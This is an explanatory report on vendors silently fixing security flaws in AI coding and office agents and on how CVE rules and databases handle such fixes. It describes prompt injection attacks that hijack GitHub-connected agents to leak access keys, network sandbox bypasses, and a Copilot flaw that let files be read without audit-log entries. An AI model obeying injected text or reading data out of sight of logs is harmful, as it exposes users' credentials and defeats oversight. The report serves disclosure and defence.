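# Silent patching of AI agent flaws and its effect on downstream risk assessment

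## What an AI agent is made of and how its flaws get fixed

Silent patching means fixing a security flaw in a product without publicly saying that the flaw existed. Many software companies once did this routinely, and some still do. Rapid7 (2022), a security company, described the usual form as "No credit, no explanation, no CVE ID, nothing". A CVE ID is the public identifier that security tools use to recognise a disclosed vulnerability. Some companies that sell AI agents now patch silently too. In these products, a language model acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or opening web pages.

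People outside the vendor have to judge how risky an AI agent is. A company's security team decides whether staff may use it, a researcher measures how well it resists attack, an insurer prices the risk, and a regulator keeps records of what went wrong. These forms of downstream risk assessment all rely partly on what the vendor chooses to disclose. How much a silent fix impairs them depends largely on which part of the agent had the flaw and how the fix reached users.

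### The parts of a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is a typical example of an AI agent. The user asks it, say, to fix a failing test. The model requests an action, such as reading a file or running the tests, and a program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model requests no more actions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls the software around the model the "agentic harness", which provides the tools and manages what the model sees. The harness also includes the permission settings, the filters, the sandbox (a barrier that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach) and the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions, placed ahead of the user's request). This layer matters a lot because Claude Code can run any command that the user could run from a terminal.

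Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* uses "agent" only for the decision-making loop and "harness" for the scaffold around it. But customers buy the whole product, so the commercial sense of "agent" covers all of it, including the hosted service, which is the set of servers that run the model and belong to Anthropic or to a cloud company such as Amazon.

The installed and hosted parts of an agent are not fully separate. This is easy to see in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because its harness is open source. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the installed program supplies the list of tools and the model's instructions, while OpenAI's server decides the order of the prompt's opening items and writes the system message. A change in the prompt's wording could therefore come from either the program or the server.

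Other people maintain some of an agent's parts. Users can connect outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for plugging services into agents, and the Codex sandbox does not cover those tools. Agents also rely on shared libraries and small helper programs. On Alpine Linux, for instance, Claude Code uses a separately installed search program with its own maintainers and updates.

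### Where a fix can go

A client-side fix changes software that the customer installs, so old and new versions both exist. A server-side fix is made on the vendor's own machines, so it reaches every user at once and leaves outsiders no old version to inspect. Most fixes to an agent are made in one of six ways.

| Where the fix goes | Who receives it | Must the customer act? | Public trace |
|---|---|---|---|
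| Installed program | Installations that update | Sometimes | A new version number, two versions to compare, perhaps a changelog line |
| Shared library | Products that adopt the new library version | The product's maker must act first, then perhaps the customer | A code commit if the library is open source, perhaps a record for the library alone |
| Server code | All users of the service | No | None, unless the vendor announces it |
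| System prompt | Users of the product whose prompt changed | Only if the prompt ships inside the installed program | Readable text in an open-source client, otherwise partial or none |
| Input or output filter | Users of the product that the filter guards | No, if the filter runs on the server | Usually only a change in behaviour |
| Retraining | Users of the new model | Only if they have fixed their software to a dated model snapshot | A new model name or a vendor's report, sometimes neither |

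"Sometimes" in the first row covers several cases. According to Anthropic's setup guide, the standard installation of Claude Code downloads updates in the background, but they take effect only at the next start. Installations through Homebrew, WinGet and the Linux package managers need a manual upgrade by default. Customers on the "stable" channel get a version that is typically about a week old, and an administrator can set a maximum version or block updates. Customers therefore receive the same fix on different dates. A customer's update lag is the time between a fix's release and its installation by that customer. Administrators can also make the program refuse to start below a chosen version, which is useful if someone tells them which version to choose.

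Repairs are also complicated by copies of an agent inside other products. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a development kit for embedding Claude Code's loop in other applications, and the kit includes its own copy of the Claude Code program. A business that builds on the kit has to ship a newer copy before its customers get a repair, and those customers may not know that the product contains Claude Code.

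System prompts look like the easiest part of an agent to change, but a change may not reach everyone who uses the model. In its June 2026 system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it had largely dealt with some safety issues by updating the prompt on claude.ai, its chat site, and that it was working on them in training for future models. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that such updates do not apply to the API, through which businesses call the model from their own software. A business using the API would therefore not have received the fix unless it wrote similar instructions itself. In July 2026, Anthropic found that safety instructions on claude.ai made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did over the API with no system prompt. These changes leave an incomplete public record, because Anthropic publishes only one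 version of its core chat prompt, which is used in some conversations with web search turned off.

A problem with answer quality in spring 2026, unrelated to security, suggests how hard such changes are to see from outside. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a caching bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and a new system-prompt line asking for shorter replies. The new line, in place from April 16 to April 20, caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. Each change affected a different share of users on a different schedule, and Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. Outsiders, who lack the change records and usage data, would presumably have even more trouble identifying such changes.

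Filters can change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same. Anthropic compared four models in its browser extension without safeguards, with the old safeguards and with improved ones. In Claude Code, one permission mode uses a classifier, an automatic check that reviews most actions and blocks risky ones. Version 2.1.283 made this the starting mode for all interactive terminal sessions. In earlier versions, it was the starting mode only on certain subscription plans. Two customers using the same model can therefore have different protection if their software versions or subscription plans differ.

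The deepest kind of fix is retraining the model. In December 2025, OpenAI's automated attacker, a model trained to find ways to hijack the agent in the company's Atlas browser, discovered a new class of attack. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model to resist it, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and moved all Atlas users to the new model. Users did not have to install anything. OpenAI announced the change and demonstrated the attack in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), but did not say when the weakness began.

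### Flaws in code and flaws in behaviour

The attack in the Atlas case was prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. If the model follows those instructions instead of the user's, the attacker can use the agent's tools.

A code flaw is different. In August 2025, an advisory in GitLab's database (GitLab, 2025) described a flaw in Claude Code that could let a file's contents leave the user's machine without confirmation. Anthropic released a corrected version and forced versions older than 1.0.24 to update. The faulty check was either present in a version or absent, and anyone with both versions could tell which one had it.

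Nobody can currently eliminate prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a hostile entry in a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can stop SQL injection at its root because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no such separation, and existing defences try to add one on top. On this view, a fix can only make a successful attack rarer or less harmful.

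The measurements mostly support this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026), by researchers from the security firm Gray Swan, Meta and other institutions, reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lowest rate matters if an attacker can keep trying, because 15 independent attempts at 0.5% each give about a 7% chance of at least one success.

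Newer results are better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's figure of no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous Opus model. These results make it riskier than it was in 2025 to claim that prompt injection will never be solved, but the flaw is not yet fully fixed. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that users will meet, which is a generous assumption, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level.

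The distinction also affects which fixes receive a CVE ID. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE IDs exist to track discrete, fixable weaknesses, and that a model's statistical tendencies do not qualify, with a possible exception for models deliberately poisoned in training. If vendors follow that reasoning, most behavioural fixes will have no CVE ID, even if the vendor discloses them.

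Attackers can combine behavioural flaws with code flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026) describes a fault that let Claude Code write files outside the project folder without permission, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes one that let code run outside the sandbox. Exploiting either fault required hostile content to reach the model first. An attacker uses the behavioural flaw to mislead the model, and the code flaw then determines how much damage they can do. Repairing the sandbox can therefore matter a great deal to a customer even when the model is as easy to fool as before.

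### How much a vendor can disclose

The fullest form of disclosure is an advisory, a public notice that names the flaw and the affected versions and explains what to do. In its February 2026 advisory about files outside the project folder, Anthropic told customers on automatic updates that they already had the fix, and told everyone else to update. Anthropic therefore discloses some fixes while staying silent about others.

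A partly disclosed fix leaves a public trace, but the product's users aren't notified. The trace may be a vulnerability record for a component that doesn't mention the product containing it, or just a commit, which is a change in a public code repository. A Claude Code sandbox fix in March 2026 left only a commit. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, it had no CVE ID and the release notes didn't mention it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* used the broader word "silently", but "partly disclosed" is more exact because anyone reading the repository could see the changed code.

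A silent fix is one that a vendor releases without publicly saying that it closed a security or safety flaw. The vendor may publish nothing, or a changelog line so vague that a reader would take the change for routine maintenance. Even attentive customers can miss such a line because the logs are kept in different places. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* cover the API and the developer tools, while the chat apps and Claude Code each have a separate log.

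Vendors have a reason to patch silently, since a description of the fix helps attackers find the flaw in installations that have not been updated. In SecurityWeek's *Silent Patches Don't Stop Attackers*, Tod Beardsley, who used to run a vulnerability response section at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, rejects this reasoning for installed software. He argues that skilled attackers can compare the old and new versions anyway, while administrators with a long queue of updates don't have time to do so. For hosted products, where customers have no patching decision to make, he accepts delaying disclosure by a few days to a couple of weeks.

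### What an outside assessor needs to know

That concession is sound, but people downstream have to make decisions about more than patching. An assessor has at least three questions.

To find out whether they were exposed, customers need to know when the flaw first appeared in the product, when the vendor released the fix and when their installation received it. With those dates, they can search old logs for signs of theft and replace passwords that the agent could have read. For a server-side flaw, only the vendor has the dates. An automatic repair ends the exposure but doesn't tell customers about it, so Beardsley's argument for hosted products doesn't address how they would find out.

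Whether a customer is exposed now is easier to determine. Once the vendor has fixed a server-side flaw, the customer is no longer exposed to it, whether or not anyone announced the fix. For installed software, the customer has to compare the version in use with the first corrected version. Silent patching of installed software is most harmful to people who update by hand, because they have no reason to hurry, and to people running a copy embedded in another product.

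To judge whether a product is getting safer, an assessor needs comparable measurements over time. Advisory counts are a poor substitute, because a vendor that discloses more will look worse. Attack success rates are better if the assessor knows which model, prompt and filters were used in each test, but vendors publish them unevenly. VentureBeat compared safety documents from four companies, the most recent dated May 2026. Anthropic gave prompt injection results for four kinds of use (tools, coding, computer control and browsing), OpenAI for one and Google for none. Meta had no report on a closed model, and its one listed evaluation used AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks.

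## Documented silent fixes in AI agents, 2025 and 2026

In at least five publicly known cases from 2025 and 2026, a company fixed or reduced a flaw in an AI agent and told its users late, incompletely or not at all. The cases involve Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft (including its subsidiary GitHub). The evidence is best for Anthropic's Claude Code, because part of its code is open and the researcher who reported the flaws published his timeline.

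### Claude Code's network sandbox

Anthropic made Claude Code's network sandbox generally available on October 20, 2025. The sandbox sends a command's outbound traffic through a filter on the user's machine, which should block traffic to any server the user has not approved. Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, reported two flaws in the sandbox.

The first flaw reversed a setting, so a user who approved no servers, expecting to block all network access, got a sandbox with no network restrictions. Guan first dated the flaw to November 2025, then to October 20, the day of the general release. GitHub user bendrucker reported it publicly on November 18, and Guan, who had found it independently, reported it to Anthropic three days later. Anthropic fixed the sandbox library on November 24 and shipped the fix in Claude Code 2.0.55 on November 26.

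The fix came quickly, but Claude Code's users were not told about it. The flaw received a CVE ID in early December. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) lists it under the library, sandbox-runtime, with the library's version number, so a user searching for flaws in Claude Code would not have found it there. The severity score in the record was 1.8 out of 10, which Guan thought too low for people who had relied on the documented isolation.

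Guan also objected to the changelog for 2.0.55, where the line closest to the sandbox repair read "Fixed proxy DNS resolution being forced on by default". He took this as Anthropic's description of the repair. The line may describe a different change, since Salis, summarising the release for an AI news site, describes a forced network setting that became optional. If so, Anthropic omitted the repair from the notes rather than disguising it. The distinction matters for judging Anthropic's intentions, but users could not have learned of the flaw from the notes in either case.

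Guan asked for a CVE ID for Claude Code itself, but Anthropic refused, saying "The root cause is in the library". That is accurate about the code, but it doesn't address Guan's complaint. He told SecurityWeek that a team using the setting during those five weeks could not have known its sandbox was effectively off, and that nobody told it afterwards. He pointed to a flaw from about the same time in React, a widely used web library. Vercel, which makes a product built on React, published its own advisory even though the flaw was in React.

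The second flaw let code running inside the sandbox reach any server on the internet if the user had approved a whole family of web addresses with a wildcard. Lyons (2026) reports in *Even Claude agrees*, published by The Register, that an attacker who combined this with prompt injection could have taken cloud and GitHub credentials, source code and data from internal services. Guan advised affected users to treat the whole period of about five and a half months as a possible data theft. No theft has been confirmed, according to the OECD incident monitor's entry on the flaw, *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026).

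Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own team had found this flaw. It said the fix appeared in a public commit to the library on March 27, 2026, and shipped in Claude Code 2.1.88 on March 31. Guan's report arrived on April 3, and Anthropic closed it as a duplicate. Guan accepts this timeline but lists 2.1.90 as the first fixed version.

The public record does not show which version is right. Anthropic's changelog skips 2.1.88, going from 2.1.87, dated March 29, to 2.1.89, dated April 1. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests a reason. Anthropic had accidentally included a file in 2.1.88 that exposed the program's source code, and it promptly withdrew that version from npm, the main public registry for such packages. Many users may therefore have received the sandbox repair only with a later version. This would explain part of the disagreement,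 but it is a guess, and it does not explain why Guan names 2.1.90 rather than 2.1.89. The dates differ by only a day or so, but an administrator setting a minimum safe version needs the right number, which an advisory would normally supply.

Anthropic did not mention the network sandbox in the notes for 2.1.89 or 2.1.90, but it has disclosed other security changes. The notes for 2.1.90 include stricter permission checks for one of the Windows tools. On April 4 Anthropic listed a fix to another part of the Linux sandbox, and on April 9 it described a permission bypass that could "lead to arbitrary code execution". These entries are inconsistent with a general policy of hiding security fixes. The people who write Claude Code's notes may sometimes not be told about changes to the library, but Anthropic has not given that explanation.

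On disclosure, Anthropic replied that "Anyone can view" the commit. But to benefit from it, a user would have to know that the library exists, follow its repository and recognise the change as a security fix. The change was also public for four days before the corrected version of Claude Code came out. Anthropic had already found the flaw, which explains why it closed Guan's report but doesn't justify leaving users uninformed.

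Guan told Lyons that he could accept a vendor not issuing a CVE ID, but that "the advisory is a must". He thinks a broken sandbox is worse than none because its users believe they are protected. That seems right for anyone who gave Claude Code access to sensitive credentials because it had a sandbox. The argument is less convincing for someone who would have run the agent without a sandbox, since even a faulty one blocks some things.

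The closest thing to an advisory was a notice that ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, published on May 21, a day after Guan's findings appeared. Anthropic does not seem to have added a record for the library later. A July 2026 copy of GitLab's database, in *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, lists only the first flaw. On July 28, Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that may assign CVE IDs within a stated scope. *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) describes that scope as the software and services that Anthropic develops, maintains or distributes, so Anthropic could now create the missing record itself.

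### Agents that read GitHub

Guan's other case involves three vendors, whose responses fell well short of a complete fix. GitHub hosts software projects and can start automated jobs, some of which run AI agents, when somebody proposes a change or reports a problem. In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, Guan (2026) showed that an outsider could hijack such an agent by posting text on GitHub and make it reveal the project's access keys. He first found the problem in Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to confirm it in Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

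Not every project using these agents was vulnerable to the attack. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from workflows triggered by pull requests from forks, although some projects override this. With Copilot, somebody also had to assign the attacker's issue to the agent. The weakness probably dated from each product's launch, because the agents read text from outsiders as part of their normal work.

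Guan sent his first report to Anthropic in October 2025. The company asked whether the attack could also expose more sensitive data, such as access keys, and he showed that it could. In November, Anthropic raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100. Google paid $1,337. GitHub initially closed the Copilot report, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce.

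Guan got that report reopened by pointing to GitHub's own defences. GitHub had added three protections around Copilot, which removed secrets from the agent's commands, scanned its output for keys and restricted its network connections. Guan had bypassed all three, and he argued that they showed GitHub meant to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub paid him $500 in March 2026 but still called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict the exposure further. So when Guan published his findings on April 15, at least one of the three weaknesses was public while its vendor was still working on it.

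The other two companies had made the attack harder. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic blocked one command and Google added protective instructions to its system prompt. Guan thought neither change fixed the cause, because both agents kept more tools than they needed. He said the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different wording, but he had not attempted a full bypass after the change. This is plausible given how prompt injection works, but nobody has demonstrated it against the altered product.

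*Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that none of the three companies assigned a CVE ID, published an advisory, or answered The Register's questions. Anthropic did add a warning to its documentation that the tool was "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and that people should use it only on proposed changes they trust. It also recommended requiring a maintainer's approval before the agent runs on an outsider's work.

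This advice was useful, and it makes "silent" too strong a word for Anthropic's part in the case. New users could read it before installing the tool, but existing users had little reason to return to the documentation. The warning, as Lyons quotes it, also omits the fact that a researcher had already obtained keys this way.

A direct notice would have let existing users reduce their risk by removing tools that the agent didn't need, giving it credentials with fewer permissions or stopping it from reading strangers' text. These measures work even when the vendor has no complete fix. Some users had pinned an older version of the software, which never received the vendors' changes. Guan told Lyons that he knew "for sure" of such users but gave no number.

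The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* partly attributes the silence to the lack of an established way to disclose flaws in AI agents. It says attackers already exploit flaws of this kind, but it cites no theft through these three products. Google's conduct that same month suggests that existing disclosure methods can work.

On April 24, 2026, nine days after Guan's post, Google published an advisory for Gemini CLI and its GitHub Action. The advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces, covers two weaknesses. In automated jobs, the agent automatically trusted its working folder, so hostile files could lead to code execution. In a mode that approves actions automatically, the agent did not enforce the user's detailed list of permitted commands, a flaw that prompt injection could exploit.

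The advisory credits Elad Meged of Novee Security and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, so it isn't a delayed record of Guan's report. But its second part describes a limit on what a hijacked agent can do, which Guan had found missing from Google's response to him. Google named the corrected versions and told users to review their settings. It also warned that some automated jobs might fail silently after the update unless their owners adjusted them. Users who received the update without the advisory would have had to work this out from the failures.

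A CVE ID followed two months later. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives June 24 as its publication date.

### Microsoft's missing log entries

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's documents, had a flaw in its audit log, which companies use to see who opened which file and when. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reported that Copilot could summarise a file without leaving the usual log entry. This could happen by accident, but a dishonest employee could also have used it to read documents with less chance of detection.

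Microsoft finished the repair on its own servers in mid-August 2025. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had described the gap at least a year earlier, in 2024. Microsoft told Korman that it would not assign a CVE ID, since customers had nothing to install, and that it did not plan to notify them. Korman published an account himself.

The fix did not restore the missing log entries, though. A company that didn't know the log was unreliable in early 2025 might investigate a leak from that period, find no record of Copilot opening a document, and wrongly conclude that nobody had read it through Copilot. Of the five cases, this one shows most clearly that not disclosing a server-side fix can do lasting harm.

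Microsoft had a similar problem with Copilot Studio, its product for building custom agents. The monitoring software company Datadog found gaps in Copilot Studio's logging. Microsoft fixed them, but part of the problem later returned. A customer who tested the logs only once after the fix could therefore have wrongly believed they were still complete. Without a version number to check, the customer would have to keep repeating the test or rely on Microsoft to report that the problem had returned.

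### Amazon's Kiro and the problem of delay

Amazon fixed a flaw in Kiro, its coding agent, in April 2026, and the flaw became public in July. This is better described as late disclosure than permanent silence. The delay gave customers time to update before attackers could read about the flaw. But for about three months, customers who had not updated had no public warning that might have prompted them to update sooner.

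Delays of this kind make silent fixes hard to identify, because every fix that a vendor discloses late looks silent at first. For example, AKAOMA's *anthropic CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics*, an online list of vulnerability records, includes a flaw in how Claude Code decided whether the user trusted a folder. The flaw affected versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, so the fix came in 2.1.84, released on March 26, 2026. Anthropic did not mention the flaw in the release notes for 2.1.84, and the record is dated May 5. During those 40 days, an outsider could not have distinguished this fix from one that Anthropic never meant to disclose.

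Anthropic had released the corrected version for the second sandbox flaw 50 days before Guan published his findings on May 20, not much longer than the 40 days in the folder case. The case would look like ordinary delay if Anthropic had replied that an advisory was coming, but it pointed to the commit instead.

### Flaws that the vendors did disclose

Anthropic publishes a fair number of records about its own products, and AKAOMA's list had 27 for the company between August 2025 and May 12, 2026. Several concern the same kind of protection as Guan's reports. In February 2026, Anthropic published an advisory for a flaw that let malicious code in the sandbox plant instructions to run outside it when Claude Code restarted. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), from the same month, describes a faulty check of trusted web domains that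 allowed automatic requests to an attacker's site.

An April advisory covered a sandbox escape that could allow files to be written outside the project folder. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Anthropic named the corrected version, 2.1.64, thanked the person who reported the flaw, and told people who update by hand to install the latest version. Users of the network sandbox needed the same information.

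So Anthropic does not routinely hide sandbox flaws. Unlike the escapes in February and April, the two network flaws were in a separately published library. The second also differs in that Anthropic says it found the flaw itself, so no outside reporter was waiting for credit when it released the fix. Either circumstance could make an advisory less likely, but two cases are far too few to test this, and the first network flaw did have outside reporters.

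Other makers of coding agents have disclosed flaws in the usual way, by publishing advisories. Google published one for Gemini CLI. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, published one with a CVE ID in August 2025 for a flaw that could let hostile content run commands on a user's machine. The same company can also handle reports differently, as Google did in April 2026.

### The known cases and the unknown ones

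| Case | What the vendor did about the flaw | How users could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first network sandbox flaw | Fixed it in version 2.0.55, November 26, 2025 | A CVE record for the library, and Guan's account |
| Claude Code, second network sandbox flaw | Fixed it in version 2.1.88 (Anthropic) or 2.1.90 (Guan), around April 1, 2026 | A public commit, then Guan's findings on May 20 |
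| Claude Code Security Review | Blocked one command | A general warning in the documentation, then Guan's post on April 15, 2026 |
| Gemini CLI Action, Guan's report | Added instructions to the system prompt | Guan's post |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Called it a design limitation and looked for further restrictions | Guan's post |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot audit log | Fixed it on the server, August 2025 | Korman's account |
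| Copilot Studio logging | Fixed the gaps, but part of the problem returned | Datadog's findings |
| Amazon Kiro | Fixed it in April 2026 | Disclosure in July 2026 |

A silent fix becomes known only if somebody outside the company notices it or the company later admits it. Nobody can determine from these cases what share of fixes are silent or which vendor is worst, because we don't know how many silent fixes went unnoticed by outsiders or how many security fixes each company made in total. Anthropic's 27 records can't be used as that total because they include only what somebody disclosed.

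The known cases are probably also unrepresentative. Guan reported five of the eight flaws in the table, so the list partly reflects which products he chose to examine. Claude Code's sandbox library is open source, which made it easier to date the repairs. Changes to hosted models and server-side filters are harder to spot, so more of them are probably missing. Anthropic may therefore appear so often only because outsiders can inspect more of its product and more of them try.

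## How a fix does or does not get a public vulnerability record

A company's security team usually learns of known flaws from scanners, which compare the software in use with lists of vulnerabilities. Most of those lists draw on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program. Its catalogue held about 327,000 records in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The program covers only publicly disclosed flaws, so a silently fixed flaw stays out of the catalogue, at least until an outsider publishes it.

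### From report to record

At the end of March 2026, 502 organisations were CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Many are vendors that cover their own products, and others are national agencies, research groups or bug bounty companies. Organisations called Roots supervise the CNAs, and a few CNAs of last resort handle flaws that no other CNA covers.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set out how a flaw gets a CVE ID and a public record. The current version took effect on August 25, 2026. Anyone who wants an ID must first go to the CNA whose scope fits best, which is often the vendor. The CNA then decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability, a term the rules define broadly to include both exploitable weaknesses and conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, even an implicit one. If the flaw qualifies, the CNA assigns an ID, sometimes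 before the flaw is public, and later publishes a record. The record must name at least one affected product and link to a public description elsewhere.

Two of the CVE rules exclude silent fixes. A CNA must not assign an ID to a flaw that it doesn't intend to disclose, unless somebody else has disclosed it or probably will. A flaw also must not be first disclosed only in a CVE record, so a vendor can't file a record for scanners to read and publish nothing else. The rules suit a catalogue meant to give people a common name for something they can read about, but they mean that nobody can use the number of CVE records to estimate how many fixes were silent. The program also doesn't require any particular disclosure policy.

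Under the rules, CNAs should assign IDs whether or not a fix exists, so fixing a flaw doesn't remove the grounds for a record. However, CNAs should not assign IDs for products that were never publicly available. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) concerns flaws in the company's internal systems, so few of those fixes would qualify even if Anthropic described every one. They should not be counted as silent fixes to Claude Code.

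### From record to customer

Once a CNA publishes a record, other databases copy it, including its omissions. GitLab's scanning database, for example, files the first Claude Code sandbox flaw under the library's package name, so a scanner that searches only for "Claude Code" will miss it.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) used to offer some protection against thin records. NIST, the standards agency that runs it, aimed to "enrich" every record with details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. It gave up that aim on April 15, 2026 (NIST, 2026). Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than in the same quarter of 2025. NIST had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but its backlog still grew. NIST's Harold Booth told a conference that "our ability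 to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

NIST now prioritizes flaws with the greatest potential for widespread impact. It still lists the rest but doesn't schedule them for analysis, and it moved its backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

The cut matters for AI agents mainly because it leaves the CNA's own description unchecked. NIST no longer routinely adds a second severity score when the CNA has supplied one, so a disputed score, like the one Guan challenged for the first sandbox flaw, may be the only one in the record. Users can email NIST to request analysis of a particular record (The Hacker News, 2026), but they would first have to know that the record exists and have some reason to doubt it.

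Product names are a harder problem. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on July 30, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said it is difficult to connect a flaw in a shared component to the products that contain it. Names are inconsistent and identifiers incomplete, so people have to work out by hand which customers the flaw affects.

Government patching orders also depend on CVE records. The US cybersecurity agency CISA catalogues known exploited vulnerabilities by CVE ID. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly newsletter on cybersecurity policy, reports that a directive CISA issued on June 10, 2026 bases the urgency of a patch on whether the affected system is exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit and how severe the technical impact is. In July, federal civilian agencies had only three days to patch a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint,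 according to a later issue. CISA attaches its assessments to the CVE records themselves, as Siemens explains, so the system does not cover a flaw without a record.

A record doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable told the July forum that a CVE record identifies a flaw but doesn't show whether an organisation should fix it first. Customers also need to know whether attackers are using the flaw and whether attackers can reach it in their own systems.

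### What the rules require

The CVE rules use "MUST" for obligations and "SHOULD" for recommendations. Disclosing a flaw falls under "SHOULD", so a silent fix often does not break the rules.

| Rule | Action | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2.2.2 | Disclose a flaw and assign an ID if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor or CNA needs to act or assess risk | SHOULD |
| 4.2.3 | Decide about an ID solely on the ground that the product uses AI or runs in the cloud | MUST NOT |
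| 4.1.6 | Treat a way around an inherently imperfect defence as a vulnerability, with some exceptions | SHOULD NOT |
| 4.1.11 | Treat the updating of a library as a new vulnerability in the product that uses it | MUST NOT |
| 4.1.11 | Cite the library's CVE ID in an advisory for the product | SHOULD |
| 4.2.13 | Assign more than one ID when products share the vulnerable code | MUST NOT |
| 4.2.1.2 | Review a CNA's refusal to assign an ID for a public flaw (a task for the Root) | MUST |
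| 5.1.11.1 | Tag a record if all its products exist only as hosted services | MUST |

Rule 4.2.2.2 comes closest to a duty to disclose. Either of its conditions is enough, so a flaw whose risk customers need to assess qualifies even if it couldn't cause significant harm. Customers deciding whether to search old logs or replace passwords are assessing risk, so the rule, read naturally, covers many flaws that a vendor has already fixed on its own servers. But the rule is only a recommendation. Roots must review serious or repeated failures to follow the rules, and the CVE Board may revoke a CNA's status, but a Root seems unlikely to learn of a silent fix.

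The rules become stricter once a flaw is public. If the CNA refuses to assign an ID, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a Root has to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must direct another CNA to assign an ID no later than 72 hours after learning of the refusal.

A researcher whose finding isn't yet public has a weaker position. If the vendor is the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) and denies that the flaw is a vulnerability, the researcher has to use the CVE Program's dispute procedure. If the vendor accepts that it is a vulnerability but won't assign an ID, the August 2026 edition of the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* lets the researcher ask a CNA of last resort to assign one. An earlier edition sent the researcher to the dispute procedure in both cases.

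The new version also requires CNAs to accept requests without imposing terms that restrict publishing a record. A CNA that doesn't comply loses its right to decide first. This could help researchers who report flaws through bug bounty programs with confidentiality terms. But all these routes require an outsider to already know about the flaw.

### The Claude Code library

In late 2025, Anthropic refused Guan's request for a CVE ID for Claude Code because the cause of the first sandbox flaw was in a library. Anthropic was not a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) at the time. The record that OpenCVE and other vulnerability databases reproduce came from GitHub, which was a CNA. Version 4.1.0 of the CNA rules, from May 2025, was in force, and its provisions on shared libraries were the same as today's.

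Anthropic was right on the narrow point that a separate CVE ID for Claude Code would have broken the rules. When several products are vulnerable because they share the same code, a CNA must not assign more than one ID. Updating a product to use the repaired library doesn't count as a new vulnerability either.

That argument doesn't justify leaving Claude Code out of the record. Under rule 4.2.13, the vulnerable products share a single ID, so the record could have named both. A record must name at least one affected product, so GitHub met its obligation by naming only the library. But rule 4.1.11 clearly provides for a separate product advisory that references the library's ID. Anthropic could have published one for Claude Code, as Vercel did for its product when the flaw was in React.

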